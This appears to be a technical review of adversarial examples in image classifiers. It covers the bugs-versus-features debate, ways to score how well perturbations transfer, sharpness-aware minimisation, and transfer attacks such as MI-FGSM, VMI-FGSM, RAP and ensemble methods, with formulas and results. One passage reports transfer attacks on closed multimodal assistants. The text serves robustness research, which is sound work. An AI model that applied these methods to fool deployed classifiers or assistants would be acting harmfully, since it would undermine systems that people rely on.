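Nakkiran measured transfer only between ResNet18s. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability*, tried a similar loss on ResNet-50, VGG16 and DenseNet-121. Their attack raises the loss of the models it should fool and lowers the loss of those it should spare. They used untargeted I-FGSM with a large budget of ε = 32 to maximize ordinary transfer.

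They varied how much the attacker knew about the model to be spared. The table shows how often the examples fooled that model.

| Models spared in the loss | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary attack) | 43–83% | 38–87% |
| The tested model itself | under 3% | under 1% |
| A retrained copy of it | 3–11% | 21–31% |
| One or two related architectures | 13–42% | 29–40% |

The attack can avoid fooling almost any model whose gradients it uses, but this protection weakens as the tested model becomes less similar to the ones in the loss. On ImageNet, examples made on VGG16 fooled ResNet-50 37.9% of the time without protection, and about 32% of the time when the loss included ResNet-18 or ResNet-34. The results for retrained copies may overstate the protection, because Wang and colleagues made each copy by resetting only the last layer's weights before retraining. Each copy therefore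 probably resembled the tested model more than an independently trained network would.

Larger ensembles reduced transfer more. Examples made on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 fooled VGG16 41.8% of the time when the loss included only VGG11, 30.7% with only VGG19, and 20.0% with both. Each added model seems to give a better estimate of what VGG networks have in common.

These results suggest that Nakkiran's 0.8% applies only to ResNet18s. Ten ResNet18s give a good estimate of what ResNet18s share, so the examples rarely fool an eleventh. The examples might still fool a network of a different design, but we can't estimate how often from Wang and colleagues' figures, because the two studies used different budgets and counted success differently.

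Wang and colleagues also found that they could usually predict from the perturbation alone, without the image, whether an adversarial example would transfer. They made examples on one model, recorded whether each fooled both, one or neither of two others, and trained a classifier to predict this outcome. With a separate classifier for each image class, the predictions were 91–92% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing.

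### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also built an artificial dataset to show that a model can be vulnerable even if the data contain no fragile patterns. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and is either all white (every value is 1) or all black (every value is −1). Random noise then shifts each value by up to 0.1, and 10% of the images get the wrong label.

A linear classifier can separate the two colours by averaging the pixel values. It withstands any L∞ attack smaller than 0.9, because every value in a white image is at least 0.9 and so stays positive under the attack.

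Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it reached 99.9% accuracy on the training set, which meant memorising nearly all the wrong labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel value was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. After only one pass through the data, the network was robust.

The vulnerability needs both label noise and pixel noise. Without pixel noise, the white images would all be identical, and the network couldn't memorise a wrong label for some of them. Pixel noise lets the network tell them apart, but it has to give opposite answers to nearly identical images, so the network's output has to change steeply over short distances.

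Theorists had already linked memorised label noise to adversarial examples. According to *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018), any classifier that fits noisy labels perfectly will have misclassified points arbitrarily close to every input as the dataset grows without limit. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues proved a version for finite datasets, assuming that much of the data falls into a limited number of small, single-class clusters.

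Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, dropped the assumption about clusters. They proved that, with enough training images, any classifier that fits the noise is vulnerable on at least a quarter of all inputs. But for images the size of MNIST digits and an L∞ budget of 0.2, they roughly estimate that this would take more than 10⁷⁸⁴ images.

The squares dataset is far too small for that guarantee. Two noisy white images almost always differ by nearly 0.2 in at least one of their 3,072 values, so it is very unlikely that any test image is within 0.01 of a mislabelled training image. A classifier could memorise each wrong label in a tiny region around its image and remain robust everywhere else. The ResNet18 didn't learn such a solution, so its vulnerability comes from the way it fits wrong labels as well as from the labels themselves. Paleka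 and Sanyal reach the same conclusion about neural networks in general. They prove that robust classifiers can fit noisy labels in some high-dimensional problems, and attribute the gap between these classifiers and neural networks to inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

Memorised labels probably explain only a small part of the vulnerability of ordinary CIFAR-10 models. Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled images in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and adversarially trained models failed to fit some of them. But removing wrong labels was not enough to make a model robust. Paleka and Sanyal trained a ResNet34 on CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong. The model was almost as robust under L∞ PGD as one trained on the standard labels, while the same amount of random label noise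 reduced robustness more. They suggest that people mostly mislabel unusual images, which have few others near them.

### The reply from Ilyas and colleagues

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples are features, only that some are. Nakkiran doesn't dispute this and presents the two kinds as coexisting. The final version of the 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues cites Nakkiran's attack as one that does not exploit non-robust features.

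Engstrom and colleagues also saw the result as support for their explanation of transfer. They reported that Nakkiran's examples fall on the trend line from their test of five architectures, with very little transfer and very little learning. This evidence is useful because it comes from changing the attack, while the original test changed the architecture. But it adds only one point, at the extreme low end of the line, and an attack that removed half of the transfer might not remove half of the learnable content.

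The two sides disagree more about what ordinary PGD does. Nakkiran calls the target-class patterns in PGD examples "feature leakage", which suggests that they are a by-product of the search. Engstrom and colleagues replied that if only a little leaked in, a model trained on shifted labels would mostly follow the visible content of the pictures, but their model had relied more on the perturbations.

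Nakkiran's own PGD results only partly support this answer. With L2 attacks the true label led by only 33.2% to 27.3%. With L∞ attacks the shifted label led by 40.4% to 23.7%, so the visible content had the stronger influence. The two teams used different networks, budgets and numbers of steps, and their results don't show which difference mattered. The amount of target-class pattern in a PGD example evidently depends on such settings.

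They also disagree about what a non-robust feature is. Nakkiran considers the 2019 definition empty, because every dataset has some function that meets it. In the squares example, the overfitted ResNet18's output predicts the colour of ordinary test squares, and a change of 0.01 reverses the prediction. The output therefore meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, even though nothing in the data is fragile.

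Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows for cases they didn't have in mind, such as a useful robust feature combined with a useless fragile one. They argue that the relabelling experiment sets a stricter standard, because perturbations that changed only the useless part would not teach a new model to classify ordinary images. This is a reasonable way to settle individual cases, but what counts as a feature then depends on an experiment with a particular attack and kind of network.

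The squares have been interpreted in two compatible ways. Nakkiran argues that they show vulnerability can arise without fragile patterns in the data. Engstrom and colleagues point out that networks trained on the squares stay robust if there is no label noise or overfitting, which they take as further evidence that the dataset matters.

The CIFAR-10 results also show that bugs are common. Nakkiran's attack succeeded on 98.6% of images at the standard L∞ budget, so nearly every image had an adversarial example close by that hardly transferred. Removing only the weaknesses that ordinary ResNet18s share, or only those specific to each model, would leave the other kind of adversarial example in place. We can't tell from the experiment how many bugs a model would have if its training had discouraged non-robust features from the start.

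### Whether the attack leaves the data manifold

Nakkiran draws the shared part of the gradient as running along the manifold of natural images and the private part as pointing away from it. In this drawing, PGD moves in both directions, while the new attack tries to move only off the manifold. Calling the attack "off-manifold" is an interpretation, because the experiments measured transfer and learnable content but not distance from the manifold. The linear example reproduces the same behaviour without a manifold, using only a difference between shared and private inputs.

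*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) casts doubt on the drawing. It approximates the manifold by the top principal components of the training data, the directions in which the images vary most. These directions contributed very little to ordinary adversarial perturbations. By this measure, ordinary adversarial examples are already mostly off-manifold, so Nakkiran's loss would have little movement along the manifold to remove. The study did not test that loss, and it could not establish whether the remaining directions contain predictive patterns. Principal components are also a crude approximation, since they describe a flat surface and the real manifold is probably curved.

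Paleka and Sanyal give an artificial example in which memorised labels lead to off-manifold errors. All of their data lie on a line in a plane. The classifier fits each mislabelled point with a T-shaped region, which has a narrow stem that touches the line and a wide bar just above it. The classifier is right almost everywhere on the line, but a small upward step from any point under the bar leads to a mistake. They designed the example to show how such errors could arise, and say it isn't an exact account of what neural networks do.

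A direct test would be to run PGD and Nakkiran's attack on the same images with the same budget, and compare how much of each perturbation lies along an approximation of the manifold. If the drawing is right, the share should be clearly larger for PGD.

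## How perturbation size changes the kind of example found

Nakkiran used a special loss to find adversarial examples that do not transfer. Ordinary PGD also finds many of these if the perturbation budget ε is small enough. When Crawford and colleagues ran PGD on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, most of the successful examples at ε = 1/255 had almost no effect on other copies of the network. At ε = 8/255, nearly all the successful examples affected the copies too.

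Kurakin and colleagues saw a hint of this in 2016, when they made adversarial examples on one Inception v3 network and tested them on another with different initial weights. Raising ε from 8 to 16 (out of 255) increased the number that fooled the first network by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the second by more than 20%.

### Scoring an example with retrained copies

Crawford and colleagues train four more networks in the same way as the attacked model, but from different random seeds. They average the four sets of class probabilities and compare the average for the original image with the average for the attacked one:

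score = JS(original, attacked) / typical JS between real images of the two classes

The two classes are the true one and the one that the attack produced. JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of probabilities, P and Q. In its usual form it is

JS(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ) ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2.

The division corrects for very confident networks, which produce large distances between any two classes. A score near 1 means the copies respond to the attack as if the image had been replaced with a real one of the other class. A score near 0 means they hardly respond, so the attack probably relied on a quirk of the attacked model, which makes the example an adversarial bug.

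Suppose each copy gives a dog picture a 95% probability of "dog" and 5% of "frog", and the reverse for a frog picture. An attack then pushes the dog picture towards "frog".

| Effect on the four copies | Average probability of dog | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0 |
| All become slightly less certain | 90% | 0.10 |
| One switches to frog | 72.5% | 0.32 |
| Two switch to frog | 50% | 0.54 |
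| All switch to frog | 5% | 1 |

The method assumes that the copies have learned much the same patterns as the attacked model. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) give some support for this in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, where they found that repeated training runs of one architecture produce very similar decision boundaries, while changing the architecture visibly alters them.

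### What PGD returns at each budget

Crawford and colleagues used targeted L∞ PGD with 100 steps of size ε/10 and scored only the successful examples. The second model in the table is a ResNet-50 that they trained adversarially with 7-step PGD at 8/255. They trained its four copies the same way.

| Model | ε | Accuracy under attack | Successful examples scoring below 0.01 | Below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
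| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5/255 | 78.8% | 9.0% | 42.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 36.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 16/255 | 14.2% | 7.5% | 24.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 3.5% |

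The percentages for the ordinary model fall steadily, but the number of low-scoring examples first rises, because PGD fools the model on far more images at 3/255 than at 1/255. If every error counts as a successful attack, roughly 22 of every 100 test images yield an example scoring below 0.10 at 1/255, 38 at 3/255, 14 at 5/255 and almost none at 8/255. From 3/255 upwards the attack succeeds on nearly every image, so the drop after 3/255 isn't due to a change in which images it fools.

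The adversarially trained model shows the same pattern at much larger budgets. Crawford and colleagues describe such models as strikingly resilient to bugs. On CIFAR-10 that is true at small budgets, where few attacks succeed, but at 8/255 bugs make up over a third of the successful examples, compared with almost none for the ordinary model. A fairer comparison uses budgets at which the two models have similar accuracy under attack, such as 1/255 for the ordinary model and 8/255 for the adversarially trained model. At those budgets, 64.3% of the ordinary model's successful examples score below 0.10, compared with 36.6% of the adversarially trained model's. So adversarial training seems to remove some bugs as well as making the rest harder to reach.

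The 32/255 row is less certain because some of the original labels may no longer be right. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) points out that large perturbations made on robust models tend to make an image look like the target class, so some of these examples may have changed class for people as well as for the copies.

Crawford and colleagues also estimated how large a perturbation budget an attack needs to exploit the shared patterns. They searched for the smallest perturbation that fools the attacked model, but took the gradients only from the four copies, so the search had no direct access to the attacked model's quirks. The average L∞ size was 0.013 (about 3.3/255) for the ordinary model and 0.051 (about 13/255) for the adversarially trained one. These sizes fit the table well, since low scores become uncommon in each model once the budget is comfortably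 above that model's average perturbation size.

They repeated the experiment with a ResNet-18 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The share below 0.10 fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 10.3% at 8/255 and 1.2% at 16/255. It fell more slowly for the adversarially trained version, from 14.2% at 5/255 (against 21.5% for the ordinary model) to 9.4% at 8/255 and 7.0% at 16/255.

The scores also help to explain why ordinary training on a robust dataset gives so much less robustness than adversarial training. Only 9.6% of the successful examples at 8/255 scored below 0.10, so most of the attacks must have used patterns that the copies shared. This supports Crawford and colleagues' view that a model given ordinary training on a robust dataset goes back to non-robust features, and makes it less likely that the gap comes from bugs that robust features don't protect against.

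### A different kind of example, or more of the same?

A ball of radius 8/255 contains the whole ball of radius 1/255, so every bug that PGD finds with the small budget is still available with the large one. Nakkiran's attack found non-transferring examples for nearly every image at 8/255. Increasing ε therefore changes what PGD returns without removing the bugs. Crawford and colleagues suggest that this happens because predictive patterns shape the loss surface throughout training, so the gradient tends to lead towards them once the budget is large enough to change them.

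A simpler possibility, which the scores can't rule out, is that PGD keeps going after the label changes. At 8/255 each of Crawford's steps is 0.8/255 long, so the attack may cross the decision boundary within a few steps and spend the rest of the run making the target class more probable. In the linear example from the previous section, PGD on model f moves in the same direction whatever the budget. A perturbation of length 0.5 fools f but only lowers g's logit from 1 to 0.78, while one of length 2.5 fools both models. The first would score as much more bug-like than the second, even though both have the same mix of shared and private changes.

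Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tried two attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that works. The examples hardly transferred to any other CIFAR-10 model, and they didn't even fool the attacked network as it had been at epoch 80 of its 100 epochs of training. This fits the account above, since an example that has only just crossed one model's boundary will often fall short of another's, even if it uses patterns that both have learned.

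Deep networks aren't linear, so the direction of the perturbation may well change with the budget too. One could test this by taking a low-scoring perturbation made at 1/255, multiplying it by eight and scoring it again. If the score stayed low, the perturbation would differ in kind from those PGD finds at 8/255. If the score rose to their level, the perturbation would differ from them mostly in size.

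The effect of ε on transfer also depends on the models. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested a targeted attack on three multimodal models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Average success rose from 4.0% at 4/255 to 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. On medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found that transfer rates barely changed between 2/255 and 32/255, staying between 75.5% and 79.0% for convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% for vision transformers. Transfer was already so high at 2/255 that any shift like the one on CIFAR-10 would have to happen at a smaller ε.

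### Flips, crops and colour changes

Low scores should go together with other signs of a bug, such as sensitivity to mild changes in the image. Crawford and colleagues trained their networks on images with random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts. This encourages a network to use patterns that survive those changes, so an example built from such patterns should survive them too.

They applied the same random changes to finished adversarial examples made at ε = 16/255. The attack had not taken the changes into account.

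| Examples | Attacked model predicts the target class | Predicts the true class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary PGD, after random changes | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Non-transferring | 98.1% | 2.4% |
| Non-transferring, after random changes | 3.9% | 85.7% |

The contrast is very large, but part of it may come from true-class patterns that the non-transferring attack added. These patterns would probably survive a crop and help restore the correct answer.

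The test also used a budget at which ordinary PGD returns almost no bugs. It shows that examples deliberately made not to transfer are fragile, but it doesn't show that the low-scoring examples PGD finds at 1/255 are fragile in the same way. Crawford and colleagues mention that stability under random changes could be used to measure bugs, though the result would depend on how strong the changes were.

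### Sharp minima

If small changes to an image undo a bug, the loss should rise steeply around it. Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss on the target class along two random directions from a low-scoring example and a high-scoring one. The low-scoring example lay in a much sharper dip. The surface around the high-scoring one curved about as gently as the surface around a natural image. (One sentence in the paper places bugs in areas of "low curvature", but the plots and the rest of the text say the opposite.)

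These plots are illustrations, and sharpness may partly reflect how far an example has gone past the decision boundary. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, tracked sharpness during a ten-step PGD run at ε = 8/255. It peaked as the run crossed the boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss on the true label kept rising. Their measure is the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights w of the last layer:

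sharpness = ‖w‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · Σ φᵢ²,

where the pⱼ are the class probabilities and the φᵢ are the activations that enter the layer. For two classes at 50% each, the middle factor is 0.5. At 99% and 1% it is about 0.02. An example that has barely crossed the boundary will therefore tend to look sharp, whatever patterns it uses. Walter and colleagues measured curvature in the weights and Crawford and colleagues plotted loss against the image, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, comparing high- and low-scoring examples with equal confidence in the target class would be a useful check.

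### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that looks for weights with low loss all around them:

minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ maximum over ‖ν‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ν, x, y) ]

This resembles adversarial training, except that SAM adds the perturbation ν to the weights rather than the images. In practice, it approximates the inner maximum with a single gradient step.

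Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, explain why training a network to tolerate small changes to its weights might also help it tolerate small changes to its input. If a layer multiplies its input x by weights W, changing the input by δ gives Wx + Wδ, and changing the weights by V gives Wx + Vx. Later layers receive a small shift in both cases. In their CIFAR-10 tests, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains against weight changes, raised accuracy under PGD at ε = 1/255 from 37.9% to 56.4% without reducing accuracy on ordinary images. Adversarial training reached 81.8% under the same attack but lost ten percentage points on ordinary images.

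Zhang and colleagues concluded that SAM makes a model rely more on robust features. They proved this for a toy problem with one robust feature and many weak, fragile ones, but the effect is small. SAM multiplies the relative weight on the robust feature by about 1 + ⅔ρ², an increase of 0.7% when ρ = 0.1. Adversarial training with a budget half as large as the average signal in a fragile feature doubles that relative weight.

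Crawford and colleagues found a different explanation when they scored examples made on a SAM-trained ResNet-50.

| ε | Accuracy, ordinary training | Scoring below 0.10 | Accuracy, SAM | Scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

At 1/255, the ordinary model gets about 34 of every 100 images wrong, of which roughly 22 are low-scoring and 12 are not. The SAM model gets about 21 wrong, of which 6 are low-scoring and 15 are not, so the whole improvement comes from fewer bugs. SAM also left the smallest perturbation that exploited shared patterns unchanged, at 0.013 on average, while adversarial training had raised it to 0.051. On SVHN, SAM cut the share below 0.10 at 3/255 from 34.7% to 0.2%, but it did not make the shared patterns harder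 to exploit.

This is good evidence against the view that SAM works by teaching robust features. The scores alone would be weaker evidence, because the SAM model's four copies were also trained with SAM, which could have changed how strongly they respond to any perturbation. The unchanged minimum perturbation size reduces that concern.

Theory also suggests that the benefit should be limited to small budgets. Walter and colleagues derived a bound on how much a perturbation can raise the loss. Flatness shrinks one term of the bound but leaves another, which grows with the cube of the perturbation's size. The bound therefore guarantees stability only over a short distance, even for a perfectly flat model. In Crawford's results, SAM's advantage had disappeared by a budget of 5/255.

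If SAM removes quirks from a surrogate, examples made on it should transfer better, because PGD has fewer weaknesses specific to that surrogate to exploit. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) found that examples from SAM-trained surrogates transferred better than those from surrogates whose training had stopped early, itself a known way to improve transfer, by up to 28.8 percentage points.

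### What the score can miss

An example can score above 0.10 without transferring. In the dog example, the average probability of "dog" only has to fall from 95% to just under 90%. Nakkiran found that 52.1% of ordinary PGD examples at 8/255 made a new ResNet-18 predict the target class, whereas 99.8% of Crawford's examples at that budget scored 0.10 or more. The networks and numbers of steps differed, but many of Crawford's examples probably changed the copies' outputs without making them predict the target class. The share of low-scoring examples also depends on the cut-off. On SVHN at 3/255, 34.7% of examples scored below 0.10 but only 0.4% scored below 0.01.

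The score also ignores the direction of the shift. If the attack aims for "frog" and all four copies switch to "horse", the score can still be close to 1. This may be reasonable, given what Waseda and colleagues found with examples that two models assigned to different classes. For two CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s with the same initial weights, they trained new ResNet-18s on the examples, labelled with one class or the other. The new models reached 50.1% and 59.2% accuracy on ordinary images, so the examples contained useful patterns of both classes, which the two original models had weighted differently.

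The same finding shows that low scores can mislead. A perturbation may contain a real pattern that the attacked model relies on heavily and the four copies rely on very little. Such a perturbation would get a low score and count as a bug, even though a new model could learn from it. Crawford and colleagues ran the relabelling test on examples deliberately made not to transfer, but not on the low-scoring ones that PGD finds at small budgets.

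Using copies of one architecture causes the opposite error. A weakness that all ResNet-50s share, but other designs lack, would get a high score and be mistaken for a pattern in the data. Li and colleagues similarly found that non-robust features were of little use outside the training method that had produced them. Crawford and colleagues accept that their assumption may fail for architectures and datasets where training runs vary a lot.

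Four copies are also a small sample. If a perturbation fools one retrained network in ten, there is a 66% chance that it fools none of the four, so the score could be close to zero for a weakness that is uncommon but not unique to one model.

Finally, a large perturbation can disturb the copies just by degrading the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses 4/255 as its main budget for this reason. At 16/255, its untargeted attack succeeded every time against every tested defence that tries to clean the image first, leaving no differences to compare. Scoring random noise of the same size would show how much of the rise in Crawford's scores comes from this degradation.

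Transfer research used to commonly set the budget at 16/255, but recent work has moved to 8/255 and even 4/255, according to *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025). On an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, PGD finds almost no bugs at 8/255, but at 4/255 they are a sizeable minority of the examples it finds. An attack's transfer rate at 16/255 may therefore be a poor predictor of its rate at 4/255.

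## Why single-step, iterative and smoothed attacks transfer differently

An attack that nearly always fools its surrogate can transfer worse than one that fools it only half the time. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested over a hundred transfer attacks under shared conditions. Most of the tests used a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 1,000 ImageNet-style images, an L∞ budget of 16/255 and ten steps. I-FGSM made ResNet-50 misclassify 99.6% of the images, but VGG-16 misclassified only 36.5% of the same images and a vision transformer (ViT) only 7.5%. FGSM, which takes a single step, fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of the images, VGG-16 on 54.6% and the ViT on 11.9%.

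Kurakin and colleagues reported in 2016 that single-step examples transferred more often than iterative ones. They made adversarial examples on an Inception v3 network with ε = 16/255, kept those that fooled it, and tried them on a second Inception v3 with different initial weights. 56% of the FGSM examples and 46% of the I-FGSM examples also fooled the second network. The iterative attack aimed at the least likely class fooled the first network on over 99% of images, but only 13% of its examples transferred.

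Keeping only the successful examples probably overstates how well FGSM transfers, because it fools the surrogate on fewer images, and those are likely to be easy to attack on any model. When Kurakin and colleagues counted every image, the error rates on the second network were 52% for FGSM and 51% for I-FGSM. But the 2026 benchmark and *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) also count every image, and both find a clear gap. In the 2017 paper, FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM in 22 of 24 pairings of a surrogate with another model.

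### Overfitting to the surrogate

On a linear model, FGSM and I-FGSM end at the same corner of the ball, so the gap in transfer between them must come from how a deep network's gradient changes along the path.

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the surrogate's particular weights. Later papers developed this into an analogy with training, in which the perturbation corresponds to the weights, the surrogate to the training data, and the other models to the test data. Attacking one surrogate is then like training on a single example. Dong and colleagues argue that FGSM "underfits" because it relies on a linear approximation that fails over long distances, while I-FGSM "overfits" because it follows each local change in the surrogate's gradient.

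If this is right, running I-FGSM for longer should make its examples transfer less well. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes such a result from Dong's experiments, in which I-FGSM's success rate fell as the number of steps grew, while that of a version with momentum levelled off.

### Momentum

Dong and colleagues' version, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and takes the sign of the total:

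gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇L(xₜ)/‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α·sign(gₜ₊₁)

Dividing by the L1 norm stops a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The decay factor μ controls how quickly the weight of old gradients shrinks. With μ = 0, the method is I-FGSM. With the usual setting of μ = 1, every earlier gradient counts as much as the newest one.

Suppose the gradient for one pixel value, after this scaling, is 3, −1, 3 and −1 over four steps. I-FGSM moves the value up, down, up and down, so it ends where it began. MI-FGSM uses the sign of the running total, which is 3, 2, 5 and 4, so it moves the value up four times. Momentum keeps the value moving in the dominant direction despite brief reversals. This should help transfer if the reversals come from irregularities in the surrogate's loss that other models don't share.

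In Dong and colleagues' tests, examples made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 22.8% of the time with I-FGSM, 28.2% with FGSM and 48.8% with MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM still fooled Inception v3, the surrogate, every time, so an attack doesn't have to be weak on its surrogate to transfer well.

### Variance tuning

Momentum averages gradients only along the path that the attack takes. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, also sample the area around it. At each step they compute

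v = (average of ∇L(x + rᵢ) over N random shifts rᵢ) − ∇L(x),

and at the next step they add v to the new gradient before it enters the running total. They call v the "gradient variance", although it is a difference between two gradients and not a variance in the statistical sense. If the gradient changes little from one step to the next, the new gradient nearly cancels the old one that v subtracts. What remains is roughly the average gradient over the neighbourhood.

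Wang and He used 20 random shifts per step, so each step needs 21 gradients instead of one. Each shift could change a pixel value by up to 1.5ε, or 24/255. The average therefore includes gradients from images outside the ball. The attack could never return those images, but their gradients still help to separate a broad trend from a local irregularity.

Adversarial examples made on Inception v3 with the combined method, VMI-FGSM, fooled Inception v4 71.7% of the time, compared with 43.6% for MI-FGSM. (Dong and colleagues had measured 48.8% for MI-FGSM on the same pair of networks, so small differences between papers mean little.) Against an Inception v3 trained on adversarial examples from several models, the success rate rose from 13.1% with MI-FGSM to 32.8% with VMI-FGSM.

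### Reverse adversarial perturbation

*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) uses the worst point in the neighbourhood where variance tuning uses the average. The method, RAP, solves

maximise over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: [ minimum over ‖n‖ ≤ εₙ of L(x + δ + n) ]

To find a perturbation that still works after a disturbance, the inner search finds the extra change n that weakens the attack most, and the outer search raises the loss that remains.

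A made-up example shows why this might help. Suppose the surrogate's loss has two peaks. One reaches 10 but falls to 2 a short distance away on either side, and the other reaches 8 and falls only to 7. I-FGSM favours the first peak if it can reach both. The average loss over the centre and the two sides is 4.7 for the first peak and 7.3 for the second, so variance tuning should favour the second. RAP should too, because the lowest of the three losses is 2 for the first peak and 7 for the second. Suppose another model has the same loss surface, shifted to one side by that short distance. On that model, the example from the first peak has a loss of 2, and the example from the second has a loss of 7.

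Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran RAP for 400 steps in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, with a ten-step inner search in each step after the first 100. This took about 3,400 gradients per image, compared with 10 for I-FGSM and 210 for VMI-FGSM. RAP examples made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 80.6% of the time, so a large number of steps doesn't by itself prevent transfer. It matters more whether each step follows the surrogate's exact local gradient.

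The 2026 benchmark compares the five attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The figures are percentages of images misclassified.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin transformer | Average of the 12 other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 | 28.7 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 21.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 33.1 |
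| VMI-FGSM | 99.6 | 70.8 | 57.3 | 31.9 | 53.5 | 48.8 |
| RAP | 99.9 | 87.8 | 63.0 | 23.8 | 53.7 | 49.8 |

Wang and colleagues report higher averages because they include the surrogate. This hides much of I-FGSM's weakness, since in their averages it trails FGSM by only 2.6 points. Five of the 12 other models are defences, and some of their errors are unrelated to the attack. The adversarially trained model misclassified between 39.7% and 42.9% of the images under each of the five attacks, and it would probably have misclassified most of these without an attack.

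RAP and VMI-FGSM have similar averages, but RAP did much better on VGG-16, while VMI-FGSM did better on the ViT and on a defence that removes noise from the image before classifying it. VMI-FGSM fooled that defence 47.5% of the time, compared with 26.5% for RAP.

### Transformed images and several surrogates

An attacker can also vary the gradients by altering the image before computing each one. The Diverse Inputs Method (DIM) randomly resizes and pads the image. Other methods shift it, scale its brightness, or mix in a faint image from another class. A pattern that raises the loss only when the image is in one exact position has little effect on the average loss over many altered versions. Adding DIM to MI-FGSM raised success in the benchmark from 57.9% to 71.0% on VGG-16 and from 14.5% to 27.5% on the ViT.

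The best transformation depends on the target. The Translation-Invariant Method blurs the gradient to approximate the average over many shifted images. Adding it to MI-FGSM left the success rate on VGG-16 unchanged and lowered the rate on the Swin transformer from 28.1% to 19.0%. But it raised the rate from 13.3% to 32.3% against DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model.

Using several surrogates averages over models directly. Dong and colleagues add up the logits of K models,

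l(x) = w₁l₁(x) + w₂l₂(x) + … + w_K l_K(x), with weights that sum to 1,

and attack the combined logits as if they came from one model. They found that this transferred better than averaging the models' probabilities or losses. A weakness of only one member contributes little to the sum, while a shared weakness contributes through every member. (Nakkiran's attack used an ensemble for the opposite purpose, to steer away from shared weaknesses.) In the benchmark, using VGG-16, Inception v3 and MobileNet-v2 alongside ResNet-50 raised success from 14.5% to 32.2% on the ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on the Swin transformer.

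On medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* also found that an ensemble attack transferred best, at 92.3%. But all six single-surrogate attacks, from FGSM to VMI-FGSM, transferred at similar rates, between 80.5% and 81.4%. This is only weak evidence against a gap between FGSM and iterative attacks, because the study used networks trained on ImageNet without retraining them on medical images. The networks probably misclassified many of the images even without an attack.

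### Better directions or just longer perturbations?

Besides overfitting, perturbation length could explain the gap, because longer perturbations generally transfer better and I-FGSM's are usually shorter than FGSM's. FGSM changes every pixel value by the full 16/255. I-FGSM, with ten steps of 1.6/255, reaches that size only if the gradient has the same sign at every step. One reversed step reduces the change to 12.8/255, and three reduce it to 6.4/255. Momentum prevents many reversals, so it should make perturbations longer as well as smoother.

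The step schedule may therefore affect the size of the gap. Kurakin and colleagues took 20 steps of 1/255, so a pixel value could move in the wrong direction on two steps and still reach the limit. This may be one reason they found almost no gap when they counted every image.

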